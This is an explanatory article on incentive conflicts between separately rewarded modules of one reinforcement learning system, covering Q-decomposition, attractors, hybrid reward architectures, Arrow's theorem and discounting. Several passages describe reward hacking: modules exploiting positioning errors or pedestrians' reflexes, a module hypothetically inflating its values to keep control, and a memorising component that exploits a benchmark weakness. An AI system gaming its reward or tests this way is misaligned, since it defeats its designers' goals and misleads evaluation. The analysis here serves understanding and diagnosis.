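# Incentive conflicts between separately rewarded modules of one AI system

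## What is a separately rewarded module, and what counts as a conflict?

Engineers often build one AI system out of parts that learn separately. A robot may have one neural network that recognises objects, another that plans a route and a third that turns the route into wheel speeds. A module is a part with its own inputs, outputs and training signal. Its local reward is the score it is trained to raise, such as points in a game or the share of pictures it labels correctly. The global reward is the whole system's score on the task its designers care about. A conflict occurs when modules raise their local rewards in ways that hold the global reward down.

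Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An imaginary wheeled robot that delivers parcels from a depot to people's doors is enough to illustrate the basic ideas.

### Learning from reward

At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge, the parcels on board and what its cameras pick up. It takes an action, such as driving forward or stopping, which leads to a new state and a reward. The reward is a number, say 10 points for handing over a parcel and minus 50 for a collision. The rule that maps states to actions is the robot's policy. The robot learns by changing its policy to get more reward, without being told which action was correct.

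Chasing the next reward is a poor strategy. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the case of a drone that serves as a flying base station for wireless users. It earns most by hovering over a dense crowd, but if its battery is low it may soon lose power and fail the mission, so flying off to recharge can be the better choice. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

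$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, then 10 points that arrive on the third step count for 8.1 now.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. A robot with accurate Q-values needs no further planning. It looks up the Q-values of the available actions and takes the action with the highest one.

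The learner improves its Q-values step by step. After each action it moves its old estimate towards a better informed one, made of the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of whatever comes next. There are two common ways to fill in "whatever comes next":

$$\text{SARSA: } R + \gamma\, Q(S', A') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S', a)$$

Here S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the robot takes there. SARSA is on-policy because it learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including its mistakes. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns values as if the robot will take the best action next, whatever it actually does.

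SARSA and Q-learning can recommend different routes. Suppose a path along the kerb leads to a spot where going straight is worth 8 points and swerving into the road is worth minus 20. To keep looking for better actions, the robot picks between the two at random one time in ten. It therefore swerves 5% of the time, and SARSA settles on a value of about 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6 for that spot, while Q-learning settles on 8. If a path further from the road is worth 7, SARSA favours that path and Q-learning favours the kerb. Bista notes that SARSA is often more conservative in risky surroundings for this reason. The difference matters even more in a modular system, because the next action may be one that another module preferred.

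### Why anyone splits the reward

The obvious way to give a robot several aims is to combine them into one reward. Bista defines a drone's reward as service quality minus penalties for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. Each term has its own weight, which someone has to set before training starts. If the weight on service is too high, the drone wastes energy. If the weight on energy is too high, users get poor service, and if the safety penalties are too weak, the drone violates its constraints.

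*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests the alternative of keeping the rewards separate and combining the aims only when choosing an action. The task was homeostasis, which means holding several internal quantities steady at once, as an animal does with food and water. The paper compares a single network that estimates Q-values for everything with a modular agent that has a separate Q-learner for each quantity. The modular agent needed very little externally imposed exploration, learned from less experience and coped better with disturbances unlike those in its training. The result comes from one kind of biologically inspired task, but it shows that splitting an agent into modules can help even when their aims compete.

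A designer who splits the reward can write each local reward by hand, or can cut the global reward into shares. *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) takes the second course and assumes that the shares add up exactly:

$$R = \sum_k R^{(k)}$$

Each module's share of the reward is its measurement of the latest step multiplied by the weight the current task gives that measurement. The method learns what to measure from the environment's reward, so no engineer has to specify it. The shares add up to the full reward, though each module still receives only its own share. Hand-written local rewards are not guaranteed to add up to the full reward.

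Modules can also exist without separate rewards. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), each robot runs a separate learning process for each direction its sensors face, and a fusion mechanism merges the processes' preferred actions into a single movement. Because every process contributes to every movement, they all receive the same reward. No module gains more than another, but this raises the problem of working out how much each one contributed to the shared result, known as credit assignment. For example, if the left-facing process steers the robot clear of a wall, the right-facing process receives the same reward.

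### Three ways to arrange the parts

Until the mid-1980s most researchers would have built the delivery robot as a pipeline. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the dominant view of the time as a division into sensing, planning and execution systems. In a modern version, a perception module turns camera images into a map of obstacles, a planner draws a route on the map and a controller drives the wheels along the route. Each module has a natural local reward. Perception gets points for labelling test pictures correctly, the planner for short and safe routes on the map it receives, and the controller for staying close to the route. These modules never compete over an action, but problems arise because each one works from the output of the one before. The main alternative to separate scores is end-to-end training, which passes the error on the final output back through every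 part.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, observed that a robot often has several goals, some of them in conflict, such as reaching a place quickly and saving power. Their importance also changes with the situation. For example, getting off the railway track when a train is coming matters more than inspecting the next few ties. He therefore divided the control system into layers, each producing a complete behaviour. The first layer only avoids contact with objects, the second wanders, the third explores, and later ones were to build maps and make plans. Each higher layer can suppress the outputs of the layers below, which otherwise keep running as before. His avoidance module treats every point the sonar detects as a repulsive force, adds the desired heading as one more force, and steers in the direction of the sum.

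Brooks's modules were small hand-written programs that received no reward. They could interfere with each other, but no training process pushed one to take advantage of another.

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, also from 1986, similarly describes human intelligence as the product of many simple processes, which he called agents. In the short essay *Conflict*, an agent named Builder stacks a child's blocks and another named Wrecker knocks them down. Wrecker needs Builder to make a tower it can smash, but the two can disagree about whether the tower is high enough yet. Minsky asks who could settle the dispute, a question that anyone who puts two modules in one body also has to answer. He considers leaving the decision to Wrecker, which set Builder to work, and then a more realistic arrangement in which a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, has activated both. Muco (2015), a set of course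 slides also titled *The Society of Mind*, reproduces his principle of noncompromise: the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. The principle is a conjecture about minds, with no experiment behind it.

Reinforcement learning systems usually combine modules through an arbitrator, a rule or component that turns their outputs into one action. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the standard definition of this side-by-side layout, following earlier work by Bhat and colleagues. The modules share a set of actions, but each has its own reward and its own view of the state. At every step, each module assigns a number to every action, and the arbitrator picks one action for the whole system. On the delivery robot, a delivery module might earn points for handing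 over parcels, an avoidance module for keeping clear of people, and a battery module for saving charge.

Some arbitrators blend. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a design with four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each proposes a movement and attaches a priority $p$ to it, and the arbitrator gives controller $j$ the weight

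$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}$$

If only two controllers were active, with priorities of 2 and 1, the first would have about 73% of the influence. Training uses one total loss for the whole design, so the controllers have no separate rewards, even though they have separate jobs and appear to compete.

In the remaining layout, one module directs another. Every half minute, a manager module picks the robot's next waypoint, and a worker module drives the wheels to get there. The manager is rewarded for delivering parcels and the worker for reaching waypoints. In hierarchical training, the two usually learn at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other's changing behavior.

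### Three kinds of trouble

The most obvious problem is that the whole system can do worse even when every module does its own job well. For example, suppose the delivery robot is at the depot with a parcel on board, and its arbitrator follows whichever module reports the largest number. The delivery module reports 6 for setting off and 0 for staying put, while the battery module reports 2 for setting off and 7 for staying put. The largest number is 7, so the robot stays. Both modules have estimated their own returns correctly, since staying does save charge, but the parcel never leaves the depot.

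A module can also gain by exploiting how its reward is measured or how other modules behave. Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Bista calls the resulting behaviour "mathematically optimal but practically wrong". Suppose the worker's reward depends on where the positioning system places the robot, and tall buildings shift that estimate by a few metres. The worker can then learn to stop outside the wrong door, where the estimate matches the waypoint. Similarly, if the avoidance module always brakes in time, the delivery module can learn to steer straight at pedestrians, many of whom will jump aside. A single learner can game its reward too, but a split system has more measures to game, and some of them are the outputs of other modules that are still learning.

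The strangest possibility is that a module pursues something that neither its local reward nor the global reward encourages. Suppose the battery module earned most of its reward in training when its preferred action won. Later, it keeps reporting inflated numbers even when the robot is plugged in and fully charged, and winning gains it nothing. That would look like a preference for control. This problem is also the hardest to establish, because an observer must first rule out that the behaviour earns local reward in some way nobody noticed. Brooks warned that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the observer may be the one supplying the complexity. An observer should be equally cautious about attributing a goal to a module.

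### The perfect-module test

Many failures in modular systems have nothing to do with incentives. If the avoidance module hits a wheelchair because its training data contained none, the module performed its own task poorly, and better data will help. A failure is a real conflict if it would remain even when every module was perfect at its own objective. Perfect modules would prevent the wheelchair accident, but the robot at the depot would stay where it was, because both of its modules were already acting correctly by their own objectives. Training them for longer would not help, so the designers have to change the rewards or the arbitrator.

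It is more useful to call a module "perfect" when no change to its own weights would raise its score, given its size, its inputs and what the other modules do, than to require unlimited accuracy. Suppose the perception module labels 99% of objects correctly and the missing 1% are glass doors. With unlimited accuracy, the crashes into doors would stop, so the case would count as incompetence. But real networks have limited capacity, and a score that treats all objects alike provides little incentive to use any of it on something so rare. Under the first definition, a perfect module can still miss the glass doors because of how it is scored.

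All the modules also have to be perfect at the same time. A planner may have learned to leave an extra half metre around obstacles because the perception module places them half a metre too far away. If engineers correct only the perception module, the planner will take wider detours than it needs to, or avoid a gap that the robot could fit through. The system will perform worse for a while, even though the two modules' incentives don't conflict.

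On this reading, systems with one shared reward can also fail the test. Two modules may settle on behaviour that neither gains by changing alone, even though a joint change would help both. This is a coordination failure. In a conflict of incentives, the better joint behaviour lowers at least one module's local reward. This happens at the depot, where the battery module's expected return drops from 7 to 2 when the robot sets off.

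Goals that nobody assigned fit the test least well. A module that perfectly maximized its local reward could keep a side goal only if that goal did not lower the reward. Many such cases would therefore count as flaws in training, though they could still be harmful.

No laboratory has perfect modules, so experimenters can only approximate the test. They can train the modules for longer and check whether the local scores keep rising while the global score stalls or falls. They can also replace a module's output with the right answer, for instance by giving the planner hand-checked obstacle positions instead of the perception module's guesses. If the crashes stop, the perception module's errors caused them, and experimenters can then check whether its score ever penalised those errors.

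## When does adding up the modules' values give the best action?

The delivery robot stayed at the depot because its arbitrator chose the action with the largest single Q-value. An arbitrator that added the modules' Q-values would send the robot out, since setting off scores 6 + 2 = 8 and staying put scores 0 + 7 = 7. Addition is the obvious rule when the local rewards add up to the global reward. But each Q-value is a forecast that depends on who will choose the later actions, so the total is reliable only if every module's forecast is based on the same future behaviour.

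### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent around this rule. Each module reports Q-values based only on its own reward, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s, a)$$

If modules report values instead of recommending a single action, the system can find a compromise that no module would have recommended. Suppose the delivery robot can take a short steep road, a slightly longer flat one or a very long downhill one. The delivery module values them at 10, 9 and 0, and the battery module at 0, 9 and 10. If each module recommended only its highest-valued road, neither would recommend the flat one, yet it has the highest total, at 18 against 10 for each of the others. Comparing totals is only meaningful if the modules measure reward on comparable scales.

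Whether the agent ends up with the best policy depends on how the modules learn. With Sarsa, each module makes this update:

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,R_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves, and a′ is the action the arbitrator takes next. Every module uses the same a′, including modules that gave some other action a higher value. If we sum this line over all the modules, the local rewards add up to the global reward and the local Q-values add up to the total. The result is the ordinary Sarsa update for a single learner that receives the global reward. The split agent therefore learns the same totals as an undivided one and eventually finds the best policy under the same conditions. Kropotov's master's thesis, *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom* (2020), gives those conditions: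 the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace and gradually stops exploring.

Local Q-learning replaces the value of a′ with the highest Q-value the module can find in the next state. Different modules may find that maximum at different actions, although the robot can only carry out one of them. The total is then too high whenever no single action suits everyone:

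$$\sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s',a) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s',a)$$

The left side gives every module its favourite next action, while the right side is the most that one shared action can deliver. Russell and Zimdars called this error the illusion of control, because each module's values are correct only if that module will choose every later action. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts that they used a counterexample to show that the error leads to a worse policy.

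Sprague and Ballard proposed the same remedy in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, also from 2003. They observed that separately optimised policies may or may not work well once merged, so their modules learn in the context of the combined task. Their algorithm, GM-Sarsa, is named for "greatest mass", meaning the largest sum. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as equivalent to Q-decomposition.

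Russell and Zimdars tested their agent on racing and scheduling, two domains that require coordination (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*). *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) uses a fisheries problem similar to one of theirs, in which a commissioner allots the catch among several boats. If each boat's Q-values come from a problem in which it is the only boat, the arbitrator gives every boat the catch that would suit a lone boat. Together the boats can then take too many fish, a tragedy of the commons.

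Bouton and colleagues kept these flawed totals fixed and trained a neural network on the global reward to predict a correction to them. On the fisheries problem and a driving task with pedestrians, the corrected values performed better than both the uncorrected totals and a network that learned the whole problem without decomposition.

### Three fruits and an agent that never moves

A small example shows how bad the illusion of control can get. An agent stands in a centre cell, with three fruits each one step away in a different direction. To get from one fruit to another, it must return through the centre. Each of three modules receives a reward of 1, once, when the agent eats that module's fruit. The discount factor is 0.9.

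Under local Q-learning, each module values staying put for one step at 0.9, because its own fruit will still be one step away. The three values sum to 2.7. Going to a fruit is worth 1 to that fruit's module. To reach either of the other fruits, the agent would then have to return to the centre first, so the reward for each of the other two modules arrives two steps later and counts for 0.81. The total is 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62. Staying has the higher total, and since it leaves the situation unchanged, the agent stays at every step and never collects any fruit.

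The agent would earn 2.7 if it waited one step and then ate three fruits at once, which is impossible. If it fetched them one after another, it would earn 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 = 2.466.

Sarsa removes the illusion once the agent acts on it. Suppose the modules start from the Q-learning values and the arbitrator chooses to stay twice in a row. Each module receives no reward for the first stay, and its value for the second is 0.9. With a learning rate of 1, its estimate for staying therefore becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after one update. The total for staying falls from 2.7 to 2.43, which is below 2.62, so the agent sets off. With a lower learning rate, this takes a few more steps.

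The 2.62 is also too high, since it counts on the agent eating both remaining fruits at the same moment. As the agent collects them in turn, the module whose fruit comes last learns to expect 0.656 instead of 0.81. The totals at the centre finally settle as follows:

| First action | Local Q-learning | Sarsa after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for one step | 2.70 | 2.22 |
| Go to a fruit | 2.62 | 2.47 |

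The trap depends on the discount factor γ and on the number of modules that want different things. With three fruits, staying is worth more than moving when 3γ is greater than 1 + 2γ², which holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1. With n fruits arranged in the same way, the lower limit falls to 1/(n − 1), so ten fruits would trap the agent at any γ above about 0.11. With only two fruits there is no trap. If someone made the trapped agent eat one of the three fruits, it would then collect the other two, because at γ = 0.9 moving would be worth 1.81 and staying 1.80.

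This failure passes the perfect-module test. Each module has correctly calculated the reward it could get if it alone chose the actions, so more training would not help. The local rewards add up exactly to the global reward, so they don't need fixing either. The designers need to change the learning rule.

### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state like the centre cell an attractor. In their definition, a state is an attractor when

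$$\max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a)$$

where the Q-values come from local Q-learning and include any weights the arbitrator applies. The left side is the best total for any real action, 2.62 in the fruit example. The right side is the apparent value of waiting one step and then satisfying every module at once, which was 2.7. They prove that an agent of this kind prefers to stay in a state, if it can, exactly when the state is an attractor. Their own three-fruit example has the same threshold of 0.5, and the agent there pushes against a wall forever.

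The agent may not look stuck, because it can also wander among similar states without ever finishing a task. Laroche and colleagues compare the problem with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. They note that a coin toss would save the donkey, since its options are equally good. But an agent in an attractor calculates that waiting is strictly better, and adding randomness to its choices does not solve the problem.

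If no action ever sets a module back by more than one lost turn, the task has no attractors. Scheduling can meet this condition, because serving one job only delays the others. Navigation usually does not, since a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. If every move can be undone and no reward is negative, a low enough discount factor also guarantees that there are no attractors. For an agent with four actions, one third or less is low enough.

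Laroche and colleagues tested whether attractors matter in practice in Pac-Boy, a simple maze game with 75 possible fruit positions, each of which holds a fruit half the time. The player earns 1 point per fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. Each fruit position had its own module. With local Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost well, but its results were barely better than those of a simple linear learner. When the modules instead evaluated the arbitrator's actual policy, with the same discount factor, play was near-optimal.

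Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also made local Q-learning work, and it then trained slightly faster and tended to finish games about 20 turns sooner. However, this makes the agent short-sighted. Five extra steps shrink a fruit's value to 0.01, compared with 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9. When the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, it hid the small values of distant fruits. The modules that learned from the arbitrator's policy did better even when their noise had a hundred times the variance.

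One of the main attractions of splitting an agent is that modules can often ignore most of the state, but this creates a problem for on-policy learning. Simpkins and Isbell give the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. The three have 15,625 possible combinations of positions, while a food module and a wolf module need only 625 each. However, a module that observes so little of the state may be unable to predict what the arbitrator will do. In the fruit example, a module that observes only the agent's position and its own fruit cannot predict whether its turn comes next or last. Laroche and colleagues prove that on-policy modules reach the global optimum if they all observe the full state. With partial views, learning is not guaranteed to converge, though it always did in their experiments. Local Q-learning, by contrast, can converge reliably with partial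 views but may converge to the wrong answer.

Kropotov tried a much harder problem, a simplified version of the shooting game Doom, using on-policy modules with reduced views. Separate modules handled jobs such as combat, navigation and collecting items. The agent learned to play reasonably well but not perfectly, and Kropotov suggests the modules' models may have been too simple.

More recent work extends the on-policy rule. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with tasks with a strict order of priority, which ordinary addition would ignore. It transforms the modules' rewards and Q-values so that their sum respects the order. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with a variant of Sarsa and lets each module pass credit back over earlier steps at its own rate, which depends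 on how predictable its part of the state is.

### The hybrid reward architecture and Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known success of summed values, the system in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), gave up the guarantee of an optimal policy. Van Seijen and colleagues argued that the true values of a complicated task may be too hard for a network to learn, in which case easier values that lead to a good policy can be a better target.

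Laroche and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, tested this trade-off by training networks on 1,000 examples from a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. An agent with the correct values for the whole task would have clearly beaten one with perfect local values. But local values were so much easier to learn that the networks trained on them performed better, and they trained faster still when each fruit had its own output. The advantage tended to collapse as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors appeared.

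The hybrid reward architecture gives each part of the reward its own set of Q-values and adds them up. Van Seijen and colleagues tested one version that used local Q-learning and another that valued each action as if the agent would move at random afterwards. The second version makes the same assumption about future movement for every module, so the values add up correctly and create no attractors. In a task with five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid, this version worked best for the split agent and learned much faster than an ordinary agent with an identical network.

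They then applied the method to Ms. Pac-Man, at the time one of the harder games in the standard Atari test set. The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The agent learned close to 1,800 small value functions, one for each map location it discovered, to estimate how readily it could reach that location. It multiplied a location's Q-values by the points for eating a pellet if there was a pellet there, and by a large penalty if there was a ghost. Splitting the game reduced the number of states from about 10⁷⁷ to roughly a thousand per value function. With the discount factor of 0.99, local Q-learning could easily have produced attractors.

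| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning system | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with similar preprocessing | 2,423 | 589 |

In the random-start test, the agent starts from points in a human's game, which makes memorised routes less useful. A3C, a standard learning method with a single reward, trained on 800 million frames and the hybrid agent on about 150 million. But the hybrid agent's designers extracted the positions of objects from the screen, told it how many points each object was worth and set the ghost penalty by hand. A3C hardly improved when it was also given the object positions, so the positions alone do not explain the gap. The hybrid agent still had more built-in knowledge, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

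The plain sum also failed during development. Scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell because the agent had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the ghosts' negative values outweighed the pellets' positive ones, and the agent kept away. The problem grew during training because the agent got better at recognising danger. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed it by rescaling the combined value of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1, with a smaller penalty for ghosts. Values that assume random movement probably contributed, because an agent moving at random near a ghost is likely to hit it. In Pac-Boy, the same kind of values made it hard for the player to collect fruits near ghosts.

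Van Seijen and colleagues also reached 999,990 points, the maximum before the score counter resets to zero, by adding a component that memorized successful moves. It recorded any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, then gave those moves a very high value the next time. This worked because the fixed-start game always unfolds in the same way. They presented the method as a way to exploit a weakness in the test, and the score is little evidence of the value of splitting rewards.

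### What splitting makes easier

In the homeostasis experiment by Dulberg and colleagues, the aims were separate from the beginning, whereas in Ms. Pac-Man the designers divided up a single score. The simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place, and could see only the nearest cells. It had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and dropped slightly with every step. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were dropping.

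In the modular agent, each of the four Q-learners earned reward for bringing one level closer to its target, and an arbitrator added their Q-values. The single network learned from one combined reward. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Each agent began by phasing out random moves over a period that the experimenters varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network improved with more exploration, whereas the modular agent matched or outperformed the best single networks even with a one-step period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreements between the modules provide the exploration. For example, when the food module determines the agent's moves, the water module gets data from places it would not have led the agent to.

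Halfway through another set of runs, they fixed one internal level at 20, far outside the range of the networks' earlier inputs. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

These modules used local Q-learning, which Russell and Zimdars had shown to be suboptimal. Dulberg and colleagues set the discount factor to only 0.5 because that suited the single network best. This low value gives later rewards little weight, so mistakes about which module will control later actions do less harm. The two agents also had different goals, because the combined reward gives extra weight to whichever level is furthest from its target, and the four local rewards do not add up to it. Some of the modular agent's advantage could therefore come from an easier reward rather than from the split itself.

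Separate values also help diagnose why an agent misbehaves. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) worked with actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. They had the critic predict each part of the reward separately and trained the actor on the weighted total. A single actor makes every decision, so all the predictions are about the same policy and there is no illusion of control. Their version of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, performed about as well as the original.

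The extra predictions let engineers measure how much each part of the reward influences the agent's decisions. If the delivery robot refused to leave the depot, they could check whether the cause was the battery penalty or the collision penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues used the method to detect and control rewards that discourage exploration. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used separate values to explain individual choices. They identified the smallest set of reward types that accounts for why the agent preferred one action to another.

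In *Strategy Masking* (2025), some of an agent's separate values stand for particular kinds of behaviour. After training, a user can quickly discourage a behaviour without retraining the agent by excluding the corresponding value when the agent chooses an action. But if the agent learned its remaining values while the excluded ones still influenced its choices, the remaining values estimate results under a policy it no longer follows. Adding them up may then give the wrong action until the agent has had a chance to learn again.

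## How can modules with different goals share control?

Adding up Q-values only makes sense if every module measures reward on the same scale. That is easy to arrange when one team writes all the modules, and Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, notes that single teams had built all the earlier systems of this kind. But suppose the delivery robot's owner replaces its battery module with one from another company, whose engineers award 100 points where the old module's engineers awarded 1. On its own, the new module would drive the robot exactly as the old one did, because multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every Q-value by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. The totals at the depot, however, come out differently:

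| Action | Delivery module | Old battery module | Old total | New battery module | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off | 6 | 2 | 8 | 200 | 206 |
| Stay | 0 | 7 | 7 | 700 | 700 |

The robot used to set off, but now it stays. The delivery module favours setting off by 6 points, but the new battery module can overrule it with a preference worth just over 0.06 points on the old scale. As a result, the battery module controls the robot almost all the time.

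A much smaller mismatch can also do harm. In one of Simpkins's examples from the rabbit's grid world, the wolf stands between the rabbit and some food. Moving towards the food is worth 0.8 to the food module and −0.4 to the wolf module, while retreating is worth 0.62 and 0.95. Retreating has the higher total, 1.57 against 0.4. If the food module's rewards were ten times larger, the totals would be 7.15 for retreating and 7.6 for moving towards the food, and the rabbit would walk into the wolf.

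### Arrow's theorem applied to modules

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no cleverer way of combining the modules' values can fully solve this problem. They drew on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow asked which procedures can derive a collective ranking of policies, candidates or other alternatives from individual preferences. Bhat and colleagues treated the modules as voters and the actions as candidates. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions an arbitrator should meet:

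- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers the same action, the robot takes that action.
- Its ranking of two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Rescaling one module's Q-values never changes its choice.
- No module gets its way every time.

If the robot has three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five conditions. Suppose a module rates the High Street at 9 and the canal path at 1. With different units and a different zero point, the same module would rate them at 5.1 and 5. If the robot's choice has to be the same on every scale, the arbitrator can't use the size of the gap. The third condition also stops it from using another route to judge how large the gap is, so it can use only each module's ranking of the two routes.

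A ranking by majority vote can be circular. For example, the delivery module might rank the High Street first, the canal path second and the park third. The avoidance module's order might be canal path, park, High Street, and the battery module's might be park, High Street, canal path. Two of the three modules then prefer the High Street to the canal path, two prefer the canal path to the park, and two prefer the park to the High Street. Other voting rules have this kind of trouble too. Arrow proved that a rule must copy a single voter if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and ranks any two options without regard to the others.

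If modules' Q-values are multiplied instead of added, doubling all of one module's values doesn't change which action wins, but adding a constant to its rewards can. In a task that never ends, adding that constant doesn't change the module's own best policy. Suppose the first module rates routes A and B at 1 and 4, and the second rates them at 10 and 4. The products are 10 for A and 16 for B, so B wins. If a constant added to the first module's rewards raises its Q-values by 10, the products become 110 and 56, and A wins.

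Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling. The arbitrator decides which module's turn it is, and the designer writes down the trade-offs between the modules' tasks. For example, a rule could hand control to the battery module whenever the charge falls below 20%. This doesn't require comparing the battery module's rewards with the delivery module's. They argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the final decision, but left open how it should choose.

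The theorem matters much less when one designer sets all the reward scales, because an arbitrator only needs to ignore differences in scale if they are accidental. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) wanted scale to affect which module wins. A module that receives −10 whenever a predator is visible should win more often than one that receives −0.1, because the designer chose the numbers to express how much predators matter. Adding up the Q-values then deliberately violates the fourth condition and can satisfy the other four. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out systems like the Ms. Pac-Man player, whose designers set the ghost penalty themselves, though they struggled to find a scale that worked both in a full maze and in one with only a few pellets left.

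### Learned arbitrators

Simpkins and Isbell replaced the fixed rule with an arbitrator that learns, called Arbi-Q. At each step it picks a module, and the system takes that module's preferred action. The arbitrator has its own reward, based on the system's overall goal. In the rabbit's world, it receives 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. It learns from the results of giving modules control, so the size of their Q-values doesn't affect which module it picks.

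To test this, they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. An arbitrator that added the Q-values scored lower than before, while Arbi-Q's score did not drop. Arbi-Q also performed equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

This result is compatible with Arrow's theorem because the arbitrator acts as the dictator. Its reward provides the comparison between food and safety that the modules' rewards lack. Someone has to write that reward. The arbitrator may also need to observe the full state, which removes much of the benefit of giving each module only a small part of it. When the arbitrator chooses between two modules instead of four actions, its table of values is still half the size of an undivided learner's.

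Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticised Arbi-Q for giving one module complete control at each step. It can never choose a compromise that no module ranks first, such as the flat road that came second for both the delivery and battery modules. In their version of the rabbit's world, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly. The rabbit risks death whenever the food module is in control, and it stops collecting food whenever the predator module is. Their own method, GRACIAS, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state and takes the action with the highest weighted total:

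$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_j w_j(s)\,Q_j(s,a)$$

The arbitrator learns the weights from the global reward. Equal weights give ordinary addition, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the rest gives Arbi-Q.

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on the rabbit's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. When the modules' rewards were on mismatched scales, GRACIAS found good policies, while addition and Arbi-Q found worse ones. The comparison put addition at a disadvantage because they had selected reward settings in which it did badly. But in Qbert, addition failed to find a good policy even when the rewards were on comparable scales. They think this is because a module's importance changes during the game, while addition keeps the module's weight fixed.

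A single network trained only on the global reward eventually did about as well as GRACIAS but learned more slowly, so the benefit of the modules was mostly faster learning. GRACIAS learned even faster when one of its modules had already been trained, an advantage the single network could not use.

### Different discount rates

Even a designer who sets every scale can run into trouble if the modules discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between work and play. Suppose it chooses once a day. Its play module receives 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Its work module receives 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The modules' returns add up as follows:

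| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same totals, so it plays again. It puts off work forever and ends up with 1.00, the worst result in the table.

On-policy learning doesn't help here, although it removed the illusion of control. Once the agent always plays, its modules correctly predict that it will go back to playing after any day of work. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work module and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the play module. The total of 0.8 is less than the 1.00 for playing, so the agent keeps playing.

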